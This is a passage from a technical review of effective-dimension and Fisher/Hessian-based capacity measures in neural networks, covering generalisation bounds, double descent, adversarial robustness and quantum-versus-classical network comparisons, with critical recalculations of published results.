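Vu (2026), in *Fisher Width*, measures the size of a set of weight changes by its average extent in random directions, after stretching each direction according to $F$. For a ball of radius $r$, this width lies between $0.80\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,F}$ and $r\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,F}$. Vu then splits the trace into the largest eigenvalue and an "effective Fisher dimension",

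$$d_F=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,F}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

This ratio has no adjustable threshold because it measures every eigenvalue relative to the largest. It always lies between MacKay's count at $\alpha=\lambda_{\max}$ and twice that count, so it mostly counts directions whose eigenvalues are close to the largest. In the random networks that Karakida and colleagues analysed, the trace and the largest eigenvalue grow at the same rate with width, so the ratio stays bounded however wide the network is.

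Vu's generalisation bound has a main term of order $r\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}d_F/n}$. Since $\lambda_{\max}d_F$ is the trace, the bound depends on the total sensitivity and not separately on the dimension. The theory assumes that $F$ has no zero eigenvalues, which rules out ReLU networks.

The experiments use logistic, softmax and ridge regression on handwritten digits, so they include no network with hidden layers. In the logistic model, which separates zeros from ones, the width rose from 0.1% to 29.5% of its value for $F=I$ as Vu increased the penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty keeps the predictions less certain, which raises $F$ and therefore the width, even though one would expect the penalty to reduce capacity.

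The rank is the number of directions with a non-zero eigenvalue, however small. MacKay's count approaches the rank as $\alpha\to0$. A reported rank always depends on a tolerance because of rounding error.

### The same spectrum counted in different ways

Take a matrix with 100 eigenvalues, ten of them equal to 10 and ninety equal to zero, and then raise the zeros to 0.01.

| Measure | Ninety eigenvalues at 0 | Ninety eigenvalues at 0.01 |
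|---|---|---|
| MacKay's count, $\alpha=1$ | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| MacKay's count, $\alpha=0.01$ | 10.0 | 55.0 |
| Trace ratio | 10 | 10.1 |
| Rank | 10 | 100 |
| ED, $n=60{,}000$, $\gamma=1$ | 13.4 | 43.5 |

The rank jumps from 10 to 100 because it counts an eigenvalue of 0.01 the same as one of 10. The trace ratio hardly changes because the ninety weak directions together add only 0.9 to the trace. How much MacKay's count rises depends on $\alpha$, since each weak direction adds 0.01 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.5 at $\alpha=0.01$.

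Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves the rank, the trace ratio and ED unchanged. For the second spectrum, it raises MacKay's count at $\alpha=1$ from 10.0 to 55.0, the same effect as lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01. MacKay's count therefore reflects overall sensitivity, which trace normalisation removes, but it is hard to interpret without the value of $\alpha$.

The trace ratio has a different weakness, which is that a single large eigenvalue can sharply lower it. If one of the ten strong eigenvalues in the first spectrum rises from 10 to 1,000, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.09, although no direction has become less active. MacKay's count at $\alpha=1$ rises only from 9.1 to 9.2. Trained classifiers tend to have a few eigenvalues far above the rest, as in the ResNet-20 that Bauer and colleagues measured, so the ratio mainly describes those few.

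### Why the Hessian trace does not approximate the count

Some recent papers treat the Hessian trace as an approximation to the effective dimensionality of Maddox and colleagues. When no eigenvalue is negative, the two are related by

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H}{\lambda_{\max}+\alpha}\;\le\;N(\alpha)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H}{\alpha}.$$

The upper limit is a good approximation if every eigenvalue is far below $\alpha$. For example, a hundred eigenvalues of 0.01 with $\alpha=1$ have a trace of 1 and a count of 0.99. But no direction is active in this case, and the count is the sum of a hundred contributions of about 0.01 each.

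Once some directions are active, the approximation fails. Ten eigenvalues of 10 with $\alpha=1$ have a trace of 100 and a count of 9.1. Doubling them doubles the trace, but the count only rises to 9.5 because each direction already counts almost fully. The two can even rank networks in opposite order:

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Count, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| A hundred at 1 | 100 | 50 |

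The approximation is never useful for ED. Trace normalisation sets the average eigenvalue to 1, so the eigenvalues cannot all be far below $1/\kappa$. The normalised trace also equals $d$ on average for every network with $d$ parameters, so it cannot distinguish between them.

### Double descent

As networks get wider, their test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the smallest size at which the network can fit its training data. The number of parameters rises throughout, so it cannot explain the second fall.

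Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to reach near-zero training loss, widening them further reduced both MacKay's count and the test loss. The same happened in a linear regression with 200 examples and 20 informative features as they added features of pure noise. They also varied both the depth and the width of convolutional networks. Among those that fitted the training data, wide, shallow networks had higher counts and test losses than deeper ones.

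The match holds only for networks with similar, very low training loss. A network too small to fit its data can have a low count and still predict badly. Wilson (2025) restates the result with the same restriction in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

The ResNet18 calculation also used only 100 eigenvalues, so the count could not exceed about 100. Maddox and colleagues argue that the omitted eigenvalues are mostly close to zero. But in a network with ten million parameters, omitted eigenvalues of just $\alpha/1000$ each would together add about 10,000 to the count. They found a similar pattern in small networks, where they computed every eigenvalue, which suggests that the cut-off is not the only cause.

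They also checked whether flat directions are inactive, using a classifier with 2,181 parameters trained on 1,000 points in a plane. Moving the weights by about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the 500 flattest directions changed none of the predicted labels. Moving them by 0.1 within the three steepest directions substantially shifted the boundary between the classes.

### Adversarial robustness

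An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to make a network misclassify it. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, compared MacKay's count with robustness in several families of image classifiers, including ResNet, VGG, ShuffleNet and YOLO. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy. Networks with lower counts generally kept more of their accuracy under both adversarial attacks and random noise. The main exceptions were ResNets on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets.

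They then examined three networks trained to resist attacks. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that trains a network against harmful changes to its weights, lowered the count by 19% to 24% on average. Adding training data brought the reduction to between 29% and 31%. In linear fits of robustness against the count, $R^2$ was at least 0.73, and a count lower by 10 corresponded to relative accuracy about 5.5 percentage points higher. These fits exclude outliers, which were mainly poorly trained models.

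The evidence for a link between the count and robustness is weaker than the fits suggest. Weight perturbation flattens the loss directly, so it would tend to lower a Hessian-based count whether or not robustness depends on that count. Khachaturov and Mullins also computed the Hessian on test data, whereas MacKay's interpretation concerns the data used to fit the weights. They acknowledge that the correlation does not establish causation.

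### The two-scale effective dimension

The generalisation bound of Abbas and colleagues requires the logarithm of $F$ to vary smoothly with the weights. This excludes networks with redundant parameters, because it keeps every eigenvalue above some positive level. Datres, Leonardi and colleagues, in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, a NeurIPS paper of 2024, require only that $F$ itself vary smoothly. Their proof cuts the parameter space into cubes of side $\varepsilon^\zeta$, then covers each cube with balls of radius $\varepsilon$, measuring distance with $F$. This gives

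$$d_\zeta(\varepsilon)=\zeta d+(1-\zeta)\,\frac{\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\det\big(I+\varepsilon^{\zeta-1}\bar F^{1/2}\big)\big]}{|\log\varepsilon^{\zeta-1}|},\qquad 0\le\zeta<1.$$

When $\zeta=0$, this is nearly the ordinary ED with $\kappa=1/\varepsilon^2$, but each direction contributes a factor $1+\sqrt{\kappa\bar\lambda}$ instead of $\sqrt{1+\kappa\bar\lambda}$. For general $\zeta$, it tends to $\zeta d+(1-\zeta)r$ as $\varepsilon\to0$, where $r$ is the maximal rank of $F$.

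Because the assumption is weaker, the theorem needs $\zeta\ge2/3$, so at least two thirds of all parameters count, including those that have no effect. The error the bound tolerates also shrinks only like $n^{-3/8}$, up to a logarithm, and Datres and colleagues can guarantee a useful bound only when $n$ is large compared with the model. Their experiments use $\zeta=0$, to which the theorem does not apply.

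They also propose a layer-by-layer approximation. They add Gaussian noise to every layer's output and treat all the noisy outputs as part of the model's prediction, which makes $F$ block-diagonal, with one block per layer. They then sum the layers' contributions, replacing the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms at each step, which can only lower the result. In networks with 976 and 4,493 parameters, this approximation was almost indistinguishable from the full calculation.

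However, because of the noise, the measure counts a weight in a hidden layer as active if it changes that layer's output, even if the network's final output stays the same. The amount of noise made almost no difference in the experiments, as one would expect, because trace normalisation cancels any factor common to all the blocks.

Datres and colleagues compared the lower version with training loss in networks of 976 to 10,041 parameters. On a dataset of forest types, a network with one hidden layer had a higher dimension at coarse scales than a deeper network of similar size, and a lower one at fine scales. The shallow network reached the lower training loss with 10,000 examples, and the deeper one did with 100,000. This fits the idea that more data resolve finer differences between models, but the scales match only loosely. With $\gamma=1$, the theorem's formula gives scales of $\varepsilon\approx0.07$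 and $0.03$ for these two dataset sizes, whereas the plots extend down to $10^{-300}$. Low training loss also doesn't show that a network generalises.

### The learning coefficient and the rank

The learning coefficient $\ell$ is the rate at which the set of good parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. It equals $d/2$ in a regular model, so $2\ell$ is comparable to a dimension. The local version uses only parameters near one minimum $\theta^*$.

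Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that

$$\mathrm{rank}\,\nabla^2R(\theta^*)\le2\,\ell(\theta^*)$$

at any local minimum of $R$, the expected loss on new data, provided that the loss is an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point). Their proof changes coordinates so that $R$ becomes its minimum value plus $\|u\|^2+h(v)$. The number of coordinates in $u$ is the rank, and $h$ is a non-negative remainder without quadratic terms. The part $\|u\|^2$ alone would give $2\ell$ equal to the rank. Adding $h$ can only make the set of good parameters smaller, so it can only raise $\ell$.

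For example, $R=u^2+v^4$ has a Hessian of rank 1 at its minimum, because the curvature along $v$ is zero there. The volume where $R<t$ scales like $t^{1/2}\times t^{1/4}=t^{3/4}$, so the learning coefficient $\ell$ is $3/4$ and $2\ell=1.5$. The direction $v$ therefore adds half a dimension to $2\ell$ but nothing to the rank.

MacKay's count is never more than the rank when all eigenvalues are non-negative, so for the Hessian of $R$ at a minimum,

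$$N(\alpha)\le\mathrm{rank}\le2\ell.$$

ED has no place in this chain because it can exceed the rank at finite $n$.

Muta and Imaizumi give an example of a linear model with 26 parameters that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. They examine three settings of the weights that compute the same function without error. For these settings, $2\ell$ is 14, 21 and 14, and a direct calculation gives Hessian ranks of 14, 21 and 12. These counts therefore depend on the particular weights as well as the function the network computes.

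The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their loss is not analytic, and tests on small ReLU networks did not clearly support the inequality. In networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the estimated $2\ell$ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. Muta and Imaizumi also derive a generalisation bound that grows like $\sqrt{\ell/n}$, but it applies only near weights that minimise the expected loss.

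### Bounds that use the trained network

Two generalisation bounds from 2026 use a dimension evaluated at the trained weights instead of an average over all possible weights. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, study regression with squared error and a penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the weights. Their dimension contains both the Fisher matrix (for noise of variance 1) and the Hessian of the training loss without the penalty:

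$$D=\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big((H+\alpha I)^{-1}F\big)^2\Big].$$

$D$ is based on how much the fitted predictions would change if one training label changed. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the prediction at input $j$, a small change in label $k$ moves that prediction at a rate of $\frac1n g_j^\top(H+\alpha I)^{-1}g_k$. Squaring these rates and adding them over all pairs of inputs gives $D$. In a linear model, $D$ is the sum of the squares of MacKay's terms, $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$. In a nonlinear model, $D$ need not be a count of directions, because a single direction can contribute more than 1. For example, a direction with $F=1$ and $H+\alpha=0.1$ contributes 100.

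For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, an average training loss of $R_n$ and an average dimension of $D_n$, they prove that

$$\text{expected gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2R_nD_n}{n}}+\frac{2\sigma^2D_n}{n}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $\sigma=1$, $R_n=0.5$ and $D_n=100$, the bound is 0.22. In linear regression the exact expected gap is $\sigma^2N(\alpha)/n$, where $N(\alpha)$ is MacKay's count. If the 100 active directions are all well above the threshold, this gap is about 0.01, so the bound is about 20 times too large in this case.

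The gap in the theorem concerns new labels at the same inputs, not new inputs. The theorem assumes that the noise has a Gaussian or similarly well-behaved distribution, that training ends at a strict local minimum of the penalised loss, and that the predictions respond to changed labels as the derivative formula describes. The last assumption can fail if a small change in the labels sends training to a different minimum. Kharel and colleagues report that estimates based on $D$ closely tracked the observed gaps on synthetic and real data.

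Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use neither $F$ nor $H$. They collect the outputs of each layer on the training inputs in a matrix $\Phi$ and take the eigenvalues of $\Phi\Phi^\top$. Each layer's dimension $D_l$ adds up logarithms of the eigenvalues above a threshold, which depends on the precision required and the size of the weights. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for a fully connected network with layer widths $w_l$ is

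$$\text{gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_l(w_l+w_{l-1})\,D_l}.$$

It assumes a loss between 0 and 1 that does not change too abruptly with the network's output. The main theorem also uses the layers' outputs on the whole population of inputs, which nobody can observe. A second theorem needs only the training sample, but assumes that directions that look weak in the sample are also weak in the population. Li and Xu leave open the problem of deriving this condition from simpler properties of the learned features.

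The sum under the root, their "Riemannian dimension", fell from 64 million to 48 million as they widened fully connected digit classifiers from 64 to 4,096 units per layer, even though the number of parameters rose from 6 million to 115 million. But the measured gap hardly changed, at 0.0205 for the narrowest network and 0.0210 for the widest. In ResNets on CIFAR-10, which the theorem does not cover, the dimension fell from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110, and the gap fell from 0.075 to 0.058.

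The dimension is too large to guarantee anything about these networks. For the widest digit classifier, dividing the dimension of 48 million by the 60,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 28, but the loss cannot exceed 1. The dimension also isn't a count of parameters, since the 20-layer ResNet's dimension exceeds its 269,000 parameters.

Li and Xu also derive a version of their bound that uses a trace, by replacing each $\log x$ with the larger quantity $x$. The trace is valid here as an upper limit on a dimension, but they show that keeping the logarithms can make the bound exponentially smaller.

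## What the effective dimension has shown about generalisation and model comparison

Most of the case that effective dimension (ED) predicts how a network behaves comes from two papers by Abbas and colleagues. The 2021 paper argues that a low local ED is associated with good generalisation, and supports this with a theorem and experiments on image classifiers. The 2020 paper argues that a high global ED is associated with fast training, and compares quantum networks with classical ones.

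### The local generalisation bound

Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss on new data and $R_n(\theta)$ the average loss on $n$ training examples. For the ball $\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\theta^*)$ used in the definition of local ED, the theorem of Abbas and colleagues states that

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{\theta\in\mathcal B_\varepsilon(\theta^*)}|R(\theta)-R_n(\theta)|\ge\xi\Big)\;\le\; c_d\,(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^d\,\kappa^{\mathrm{ED}/2}\exp\Big(-\frac{16\pi M^2\varepsilon^2\log n}{B^2\gamma}\Big),\qquad \xi=\frac{4M\varepsilon}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

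The left-hand side is the probability that at least one network in the ball has a generalisation gap of $\xi$ or more. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem is informative only when the right-hand side is below 1. It makes these assumptions:

- The normalised Fisher matrix $\bar F$ has full rank at every parameter setting.
- The logarithm of $\bar F$ changes at a rate of at most $\Lambda$ as the weights move.
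- The loss stays within a range of width $B$.
- The predictions are Lipschitz in the weights and the loss is Lipschitz in the predictions, meaning that a small change in one causes at most a proportionate change in the other. $M$ is the product of the two constants of proportionality.

The full-rank condition fails for the leaky ReLU networks in the paper's experiments. According to a footnote, the condition can be relaxed as in the 2020 paper, which replaces the model with a discretised version. The Lipschitz condition excludes cross-entropy, which rises without limit as the probability of the correct label goes to zero. An appendix contains a proof under a weaker continuity condition, but the loss must still be bounded, so cross-entropy would qualify only if the probabilities were kept away from zero.

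The proof has three steps. The first covers the ball with boxes of side $\varepsilon/\sqrt\kappa$, measured with $\bar F$ as the metric, and shows that $c_d(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^d\kappa^{\mathrm{ED}/2}$ boxes are enough. ED enters the proof only through this number. The second step concerns a single box, where the losses vary so little that if any network has a gap of $\xi$, the network at the centre has a gap of at least $\xi/2$. The probability of such a gap at the centre is at most $2\exp(-n\xi^2/2B^2)$ by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities strays far from its expected value. The third step uses a union bound to show that the probability of a gap of $\xi$ in any of the boxes is at most the number of boxes times the bound for one box.

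The first two steps measure distance differently, which leaves a gap in the argument. The boxes are small in the Fisher metric, whereas the Lipschitz condition uses ordinary distance between weights. Along a direction with a normalised eigenvalue of 0.0001, a box's ordinary length is 100 times its Fisher length, so the condition no longer guarantees that the loss changes by less than $\xi/2$. Using ordinary distance throughout would repair the argument, but the number of boxes would then grow like $\kappa^{d/2}$, and every parameter would count towards the exponent. Alternatively, one could assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the Fisher distance, but this is not the theorem's assumption.

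A more basic problem is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen independently of the training data, and a trained network is chosen because it fits them. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes. Its training error is zero and its error on new images is about 90%, a gap that Hoeffding's inequality makes practically impossible for a network fixed in advance. The theorem therefore covers a ball around a point picked beforehand, but not the case that matters, a ball around the trained weights. A valid version would have to hold simultaneously for every ball in which training might end, which would again require counting boxes over the whole parameter space.

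### The numerical check

Abbas and colleagues evaluate the right-hand side for a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters and report that it is practically zero. They set $\gamma=0.003$, $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ and $M=B=1$, and replace $c_d(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^d$ by $2\sqrt d$. The 2020 paper gives $2\sqrt d$ only for a Fisher matrix that does not depend on the weights.

Putting their first row into the printed formula gives a very different result. With $n=500{,}000$ and an ED of 23,474,

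$$\kappa=\frac{0.003\times500{,}000}{2\pi\times13.12}=18.2,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{ED}}2\log\kappa=11{,}737\times2.901\approx34{,}049,$$

$$\frac{16\pi\varepsilon^2\log n}{\gamma}=\frac{50.27\times13.12}{0.003\times500{,}000}\approx0.44.$$

The constant $2\sqrt d$ adds about 6, so the logarithm of the right-hand side is about $+34{,}055$. The paper reports $-98{,}507$. The other rows differ in the same way:

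| $n$ | ED | Tolerance $\xi$ | Reported logarithm | Logarithm from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 23,474 | 0.00132 | −98,507 | +34,055 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,285 | 0.00068 | −91,345 | +44,795 |
| 2,000,000 | 27,594 | 0.00034 | −79,921 | +57,773 |
| 5,000,000 | 31,106 | 0.00014 | −59,307 | +78,424 |
| 10,000,000 | 33,933 | 0.00007 | −40,316 | +96,565 |

The bound is vacuous in every row: it says only that a probability is at most $e^{34{,}055}$ or more.

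Two changes to the formula reproduce all five reported values to within 7. One is to set $\varepsilon=1$ in the exponent, which raises the exponent from 0.44 to about 220,000 in the first row. The other is to compute $\kappa$ as $\gamma n/2$ multiplied by $\pi\log n$ instead of divided by it, as a computer does if the brackets around $2\pi\log n$ are missing. The reported values therefore probably come from a calculation error. There is also evidence against the reported result in the paper's text, according to which the bound becomes vacuous for large $n$ if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ with $p<\tfrac12$, and the radius in the table shrinks even faster.

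How large would the tolerance have to be? With $M=B=1$, and leaving out $c_d$ and $\Lambda$, the right-hand side is below 1 only if

$$\xi>\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ED}\,\log\kappa}{n}}.$$

In the first row this is 0.37, about 280 times the tolerance in the table, and in the last row it is 0.14. A guarantee that the gap is below 0.37 would be weak but still informative, since a loss with a range of 1 allows gaps of up to 1. However, it would need a ball of radius 0.39 instead of 0.0014, which is large enough for changes in $F$ to matter. With $\Lambda=1$, the factor $(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^d$ adds about 33,000 to the logarithm, nearly as much as the ED term.

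With the real training set of 60,000 images and the same $\kappa$ of 18, the smallest useful tolerance is 1.07, more than the largest possible gap. For the CIFAR-10 network with an ED of 2.19 million, the smallest useful tolerance is about 16. So the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for any of these networks at its real training size, and the evidence that local ED tracks generalisation has to come from experiments.

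### Wider networks

Abbas and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10, widening the hidden layers in steps. They trained each network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 50. They computed normalised local ED at the trained weights and used the test error to estimate the generalisation error. They repeated the experiment with ten random initialisations.

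On both datasets, the average test error and the average normalised ED fell as the networks grew. Abbas and colleagues take this as evidence that ED captures generalisation. They plot the results but don't give a correlation coefficient.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because normalised ED is ED divided by $d$, and $d$ grows along the horizontal axis. As shown earlier, adding idle parameters is enough to lower normalised ED. If a network had 10,000 equally active directions at every size in the MNIST experiment, its normalised ED at $\kappa=868$ would fall from 0.55 at 20,000 parameters to 0.13 at 100,000. The quantity $1/d$, which does not depend on the data or the training, would also fall along with the test error.

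A fair test would therefore check whether normalised ED predicts anything beyond what $1/d$ predicts. Plotting ED itself would also help. If ED fell as the networks widened, that would be a real finding, similar to the falling count that Maddox and colleagues found in wide ResNets. If ED rose, the generalisation bound would give the wrong trend, because it contains ED rather than ED divided by $d$. K-FAC complicates both comparisons because it may inflate ED by different amounts at different widths.

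### Random labels

In their other experiment, Abbas and colleagues kept network size fixed, at about 100,000 parameters for MNIST and ten million for CIFAR-10, and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training labels with random ones. They trained each network until it fitted every label or reached 600 epochs, and again averaged over ten initialisations. Test error and normalised ED both rose with the share of random labels.

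This result is more convincing because $d$ is constant, so dividing by it cannot create the trend. It is also plausible that a network needs more of its parameters to memorise arbitrary labels than to learn a pattern. Bauer and colleagues independently saw a change in the Fisher spectrum after shuffling labels that would also tend to raise ED. They averaged over the model's own labels, whereas Abbas and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, whose spectrum can also change with the remaining training errors.

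Random labels are nevertheless an easy test, because the networks learned from different data and any measure that distinguishes memorising from learning will pass. In practice, people usually have to choose between networks trained on the same data, whose test errors may differ by a percentage point or two. The experiment has only five noise levels and one architecture per dataset, so it gives little evidence about whether the effective dimension can guide that choice.

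There is even less evidence on how ED compares with other measures. In a table of capacity measures, Abbas and colleagues list local ED as the only one that correlates with generalisation, and say that margin-based, norm-based and sharpness-based measures do not. Their own experiments compute only ED, so the table compares their new results for ED with earlier results for the other measures on different networks. They call for tests with larger models, other datasets and other optimisers.

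### Quantum and classical networks

A quantum neural network is a circuit that acts on qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Some operations rotate the qubits by angles that depend on the input, and others by angles that training adjusts. Measuring the qubits yields a string of bits, and Abbas and colleagues assign the input to class 0 if the string has an even number of ones and to class 1 if it has an odd number.

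In their 2020 paper, Abbas and colleagues compare three kinds of model, each with 40 parameters, four inputs and two classes. The first is a quantum network whose input encoding is thought to be hard for an ordinary computer to simulate. The second is a quantum network with a simpler encoding, and the third is a classical feedforward network. From all fully connected layouts with 40 parameters, they chose the classical network whose Fisher matrix had the highest average rank, so the selection favoured the classical side.

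The classical network's spectrum had a few very large eigenvalues and many indistinguishable from zero. The simpler quantum network also had mostly small eigenvalues, but its largest were less extreme. The quantum network with the harder encoding had a much more even spectrum without outliers. Its ED was the highest at every data size in the study, followed by the simpler quantum network and then the classical one.

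Trace normalisation leaves only the evenness of the spectrum, so this ranking mostly restates what the spectra show. It also describes random weights and random inputs. To link the result to learning, Abbas and colleagues trained eight-parameter versions of all three kinds of model on two classes of the Iris dataset of flower measurements, for 100 steps from each of 100 random starting points. The quantum network with the harder encoding reached the lowest average loss and varied least between runs. A single run on a 27-qubit IBM quantum computer, with a simplified circuit, did even better. Abbas and colleagues concluded that well-designed quantum networks offer an advantage in both ED and training speed.

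### A better classical rival

Mingard, Pointing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the equivalence between quantum neural networks and perceptrons*, examined the code behind the training comparison. They found that the classical network had layers of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 2 units, so all the information about a flower had to pass through three single-unit layers in a row. They replaced this network with a perceptron, which connects the four inputs directly to the two outputs. The perceptron also has eight parameters, and it reached a loss close to zero, well below both the quantum network and the original classical one.

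The task was also very easy. The two Iris classes in the experiment, setosa and versicolor, are linearly separable (a flat boundary divides them perfectly), so even a perceptron can learn them. Mingard and colleagues argue that the result reflects a weak classical baseline rather than a quantum advantage.

Their objection concerns only the training result and leaves open how useful ED is. The ED comparison with 40 parameters used a different classical network, but the two eight-parameter classical models also test ED. In the perceptron, only the difference between the two output scores affects the probabilities, so the eight weights act through four differences and $F$ has rank 4. In the bottleneck network, small changes to the four later weights only rescale the difference between the scores, and changing the four input weights together can do the same, so $F$ also has rank 4. With unlimited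 data, both models therefore have an ED of 4, yet one learned the task almost perfectly and the other came last or close to last.

### When the target is within reach

Pastori and colleagues asked whether a higher ED makes training easier. They used their Fourier regression models, whose ED depends on how quickly the strengths of the fixed functions decay. They call a model *biased* towards a target if some setting of its parameters reproduces the target exactly, and *unbiased* otherwise.

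Pastori and colleagues built the models in pairs. The high-ED model kept all its strengths, while the low-ED model had smaller strengths for every function beyond the first few. In one set of experiments, the models had one input, 17 functions and seven parameters, and learned from 25 data points. For each pair, they recorded the lowest training error reached, averaged over 30 random starts.

Among biased models, the model with the lower effective dimension (ED) reached the lower error, and its advantage grew with the difference in ED, whereas among unbiased models the one with the higher ED usually did better. The same pattern held in larger models with four inputs, 24 parameters and 1,296 data points. It also held when the biased models could only approximate the target, as long as the mismatch was small. With more parameters than functions, the advantage of low ED among biased models shrank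 but did not disappear.

The link between $F$ and gradient training helps explain this. In these regression models, the non-zero eigenvalues of $F$ match the rates at which the model learns different components of the target. A steep spectrum means the model learns a few components quickly and the others slowly, which helps if the target consists of the fast components. If the target is unrelated to the model, an even spectrum gives the model more ways to approach it.

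The advantage of low ED also depended on which functions Pastori and colleagues weakened. In their biased models, the target used only the first few functions, and they weakened the others. Weakening the functions the target used could lower ED just as much, but it would make training harder. ED cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the eigenvalues of $F$, not on the target. The experiments measured training error, so they do not show how ED and bias affect generalisation.

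### Cloud cover

*Quantum Neural Networks for Cloud Cover Parameterizations in Climate Models*, from the same research group, repeats the quantum-classical comparison on a realistic task. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to show individual clouds. The networks use quantities such as humidity, temperature and pressure to estimate what fraction of a cell is cloudy.

The comparison of spectra used two quantum networks with 109 and 114 parameters and a classical network with 119. As in the 2020 paper, the quantum networks had flatter Fisher spectra and a higher normalised ED, though the sampling problems described earlier may have exaggerated the difference in ED. The researchers then trained each network from 200 random starting points on 100,000 examples. Despite their flatter spectra, the quantum networks learned at about the same speed as the classical one and reached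 similar losses, with the classical network slightly ahead.

Unlike the Fourier experiments, this study also measured performance on new data. As the training set grew, the test errors of the quantum and classical networks fell at about the same rate, though the classical networks were slightly better once data were plentiful. Among larger networks with about 200 parameters and eight inputs, the classical network's $R^2$ was about 0.01 higher at most altitudes. The researchers suggest that the classical networks may suit this task slightly better, which is consistent with the finding that the match between model and target matters.

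### Fluid simulation

Birk and colleagues used the effective dimension to help design a quantum circuit for the lattice Boltzmann method. This method simulates a fluid as groups of particles that move between grid points and collide there. The circuit learns to replace the collision step. They varied the number of qubits, the number of trainable rotations per qubit and the number of times the circuit receives its input.

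The effective dimension (ED) rose with every added layer, while ED per parameter fell in nearly all cases. Circuits with three rotations per qubit had a higher ED than circuits with one, but a lower ED per parameter. Six-qubit circuits had a higher ED than three-qubit circuits, but no advantage per parameter. Birk and colleagues chose three qubits, partly because of the ED per parameter, and trained only three-qubit circuits in the comparison that followed.

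In Birk and colleagues' comparison, the median error on held-out data fell each time they increased the number of times the circuit received its input, from one to six, but each increase helped less than the one before. Higher ED went with lower error, as did lower ED per parameter in most cases. Neither result shows that ED predicts accuracy, because repeating the input also lets a circuit represent higher frequencies and therefore more complicated functions. The apparent match between slowing ED growth and slowing improvement is weak evidence, because the ED estimates used only ten inputs, which would slow their growth anyway. Birk and colleagues also found that circuits with less entanglement than random quantum states could be competitive, so entanglement, another popular circuit measure, was not a reliable guide either.

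### What a high value supports

A high effective dimension, properly estimated, shows that a model's sensitivity is spread over many parameter directions for the chosen inputs, region and resolution. If two circuits have the same number of parameters but one has a much lower effective dimension, the parameters in that circuit duplicate one another more or differ more in how strongly they affect the output, and a designer may be able to remove some of them.

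The 2020 paper treats a high ED as a strength, because a model with more active directions can fit more functions. But a high ED also means more boxes, which weakens the guarantee in the generalisation bounds. By the paper's own theorem, the quantum network with the highest ED has the weakest guarantee of the three models, other things being equal. These two readings are compatible, because the error on new data is the training error plus the generalisation gap, and extra capacity can lower the training error while widening the gap. ED alone therefore cannot predict the error on new data.

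Mingard and colleagues proved that a broad class of quantum networks is equivalent to a perceptron whose inputs are products of pairs of encoded input values. They then tested several encodings on 100 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. For each function, the models trained on 64 strings and predicted the values of the other 64.

With *basis encoding*, each string has its own coordinate, so the equivalent perceptron is a lookup table with one relevant weight per string and can represent every possible function. With squared error and all strings equally likely, its Fisher matrix over these 128 weights is a multiple of the identity. Its eigenvalues are therefore all equal, and normalised ED is as high as any single Fisher matrix allows. But learning the value for one string changes nothing for the others, and the test error was 50% for every function, no better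 than guessing. An ordinary network with one hidden layer can also represent all these functions, but it is biased towards simple ones, and it predicted those much better.

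## Measuring sensitivity with the Hessian trace

Trace normalisation removes overall sensitivity from the effective dimension. The Hessian trace measures overall sensitivity, but of the loss rather than the predictions. It gives the average rise in loss when a small random error is added to every weight at once.

### The average effect of noise

Add independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and let $u$ be the vector of these errors. In the quadratic approximation of the loss, the gradient term $\nabla L^\top u$ averages to zero. In the curvature term $\tfrac12\,u^\top Hu$, products of two different errors also average to zero, while each squared error averages $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

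$$\mathbb E\big[L(\theta+u)\big]-L(\theta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_iH_{ii}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

For example, noise of $\sigma=0.01$ and a trace of 1,000 give an expected rise of 0.05.

This average is correct even away from a minimum, but it is harder to measure and interpret there. In a single draw, the gradient term is proportional to $\sigma$ and the curvature term to $\sigma^2$, so the gradient term can be much larger when $\sigma$ is small. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) removes the gradient term by averaging the loss at $\theta+u$ and $\theta-u$.

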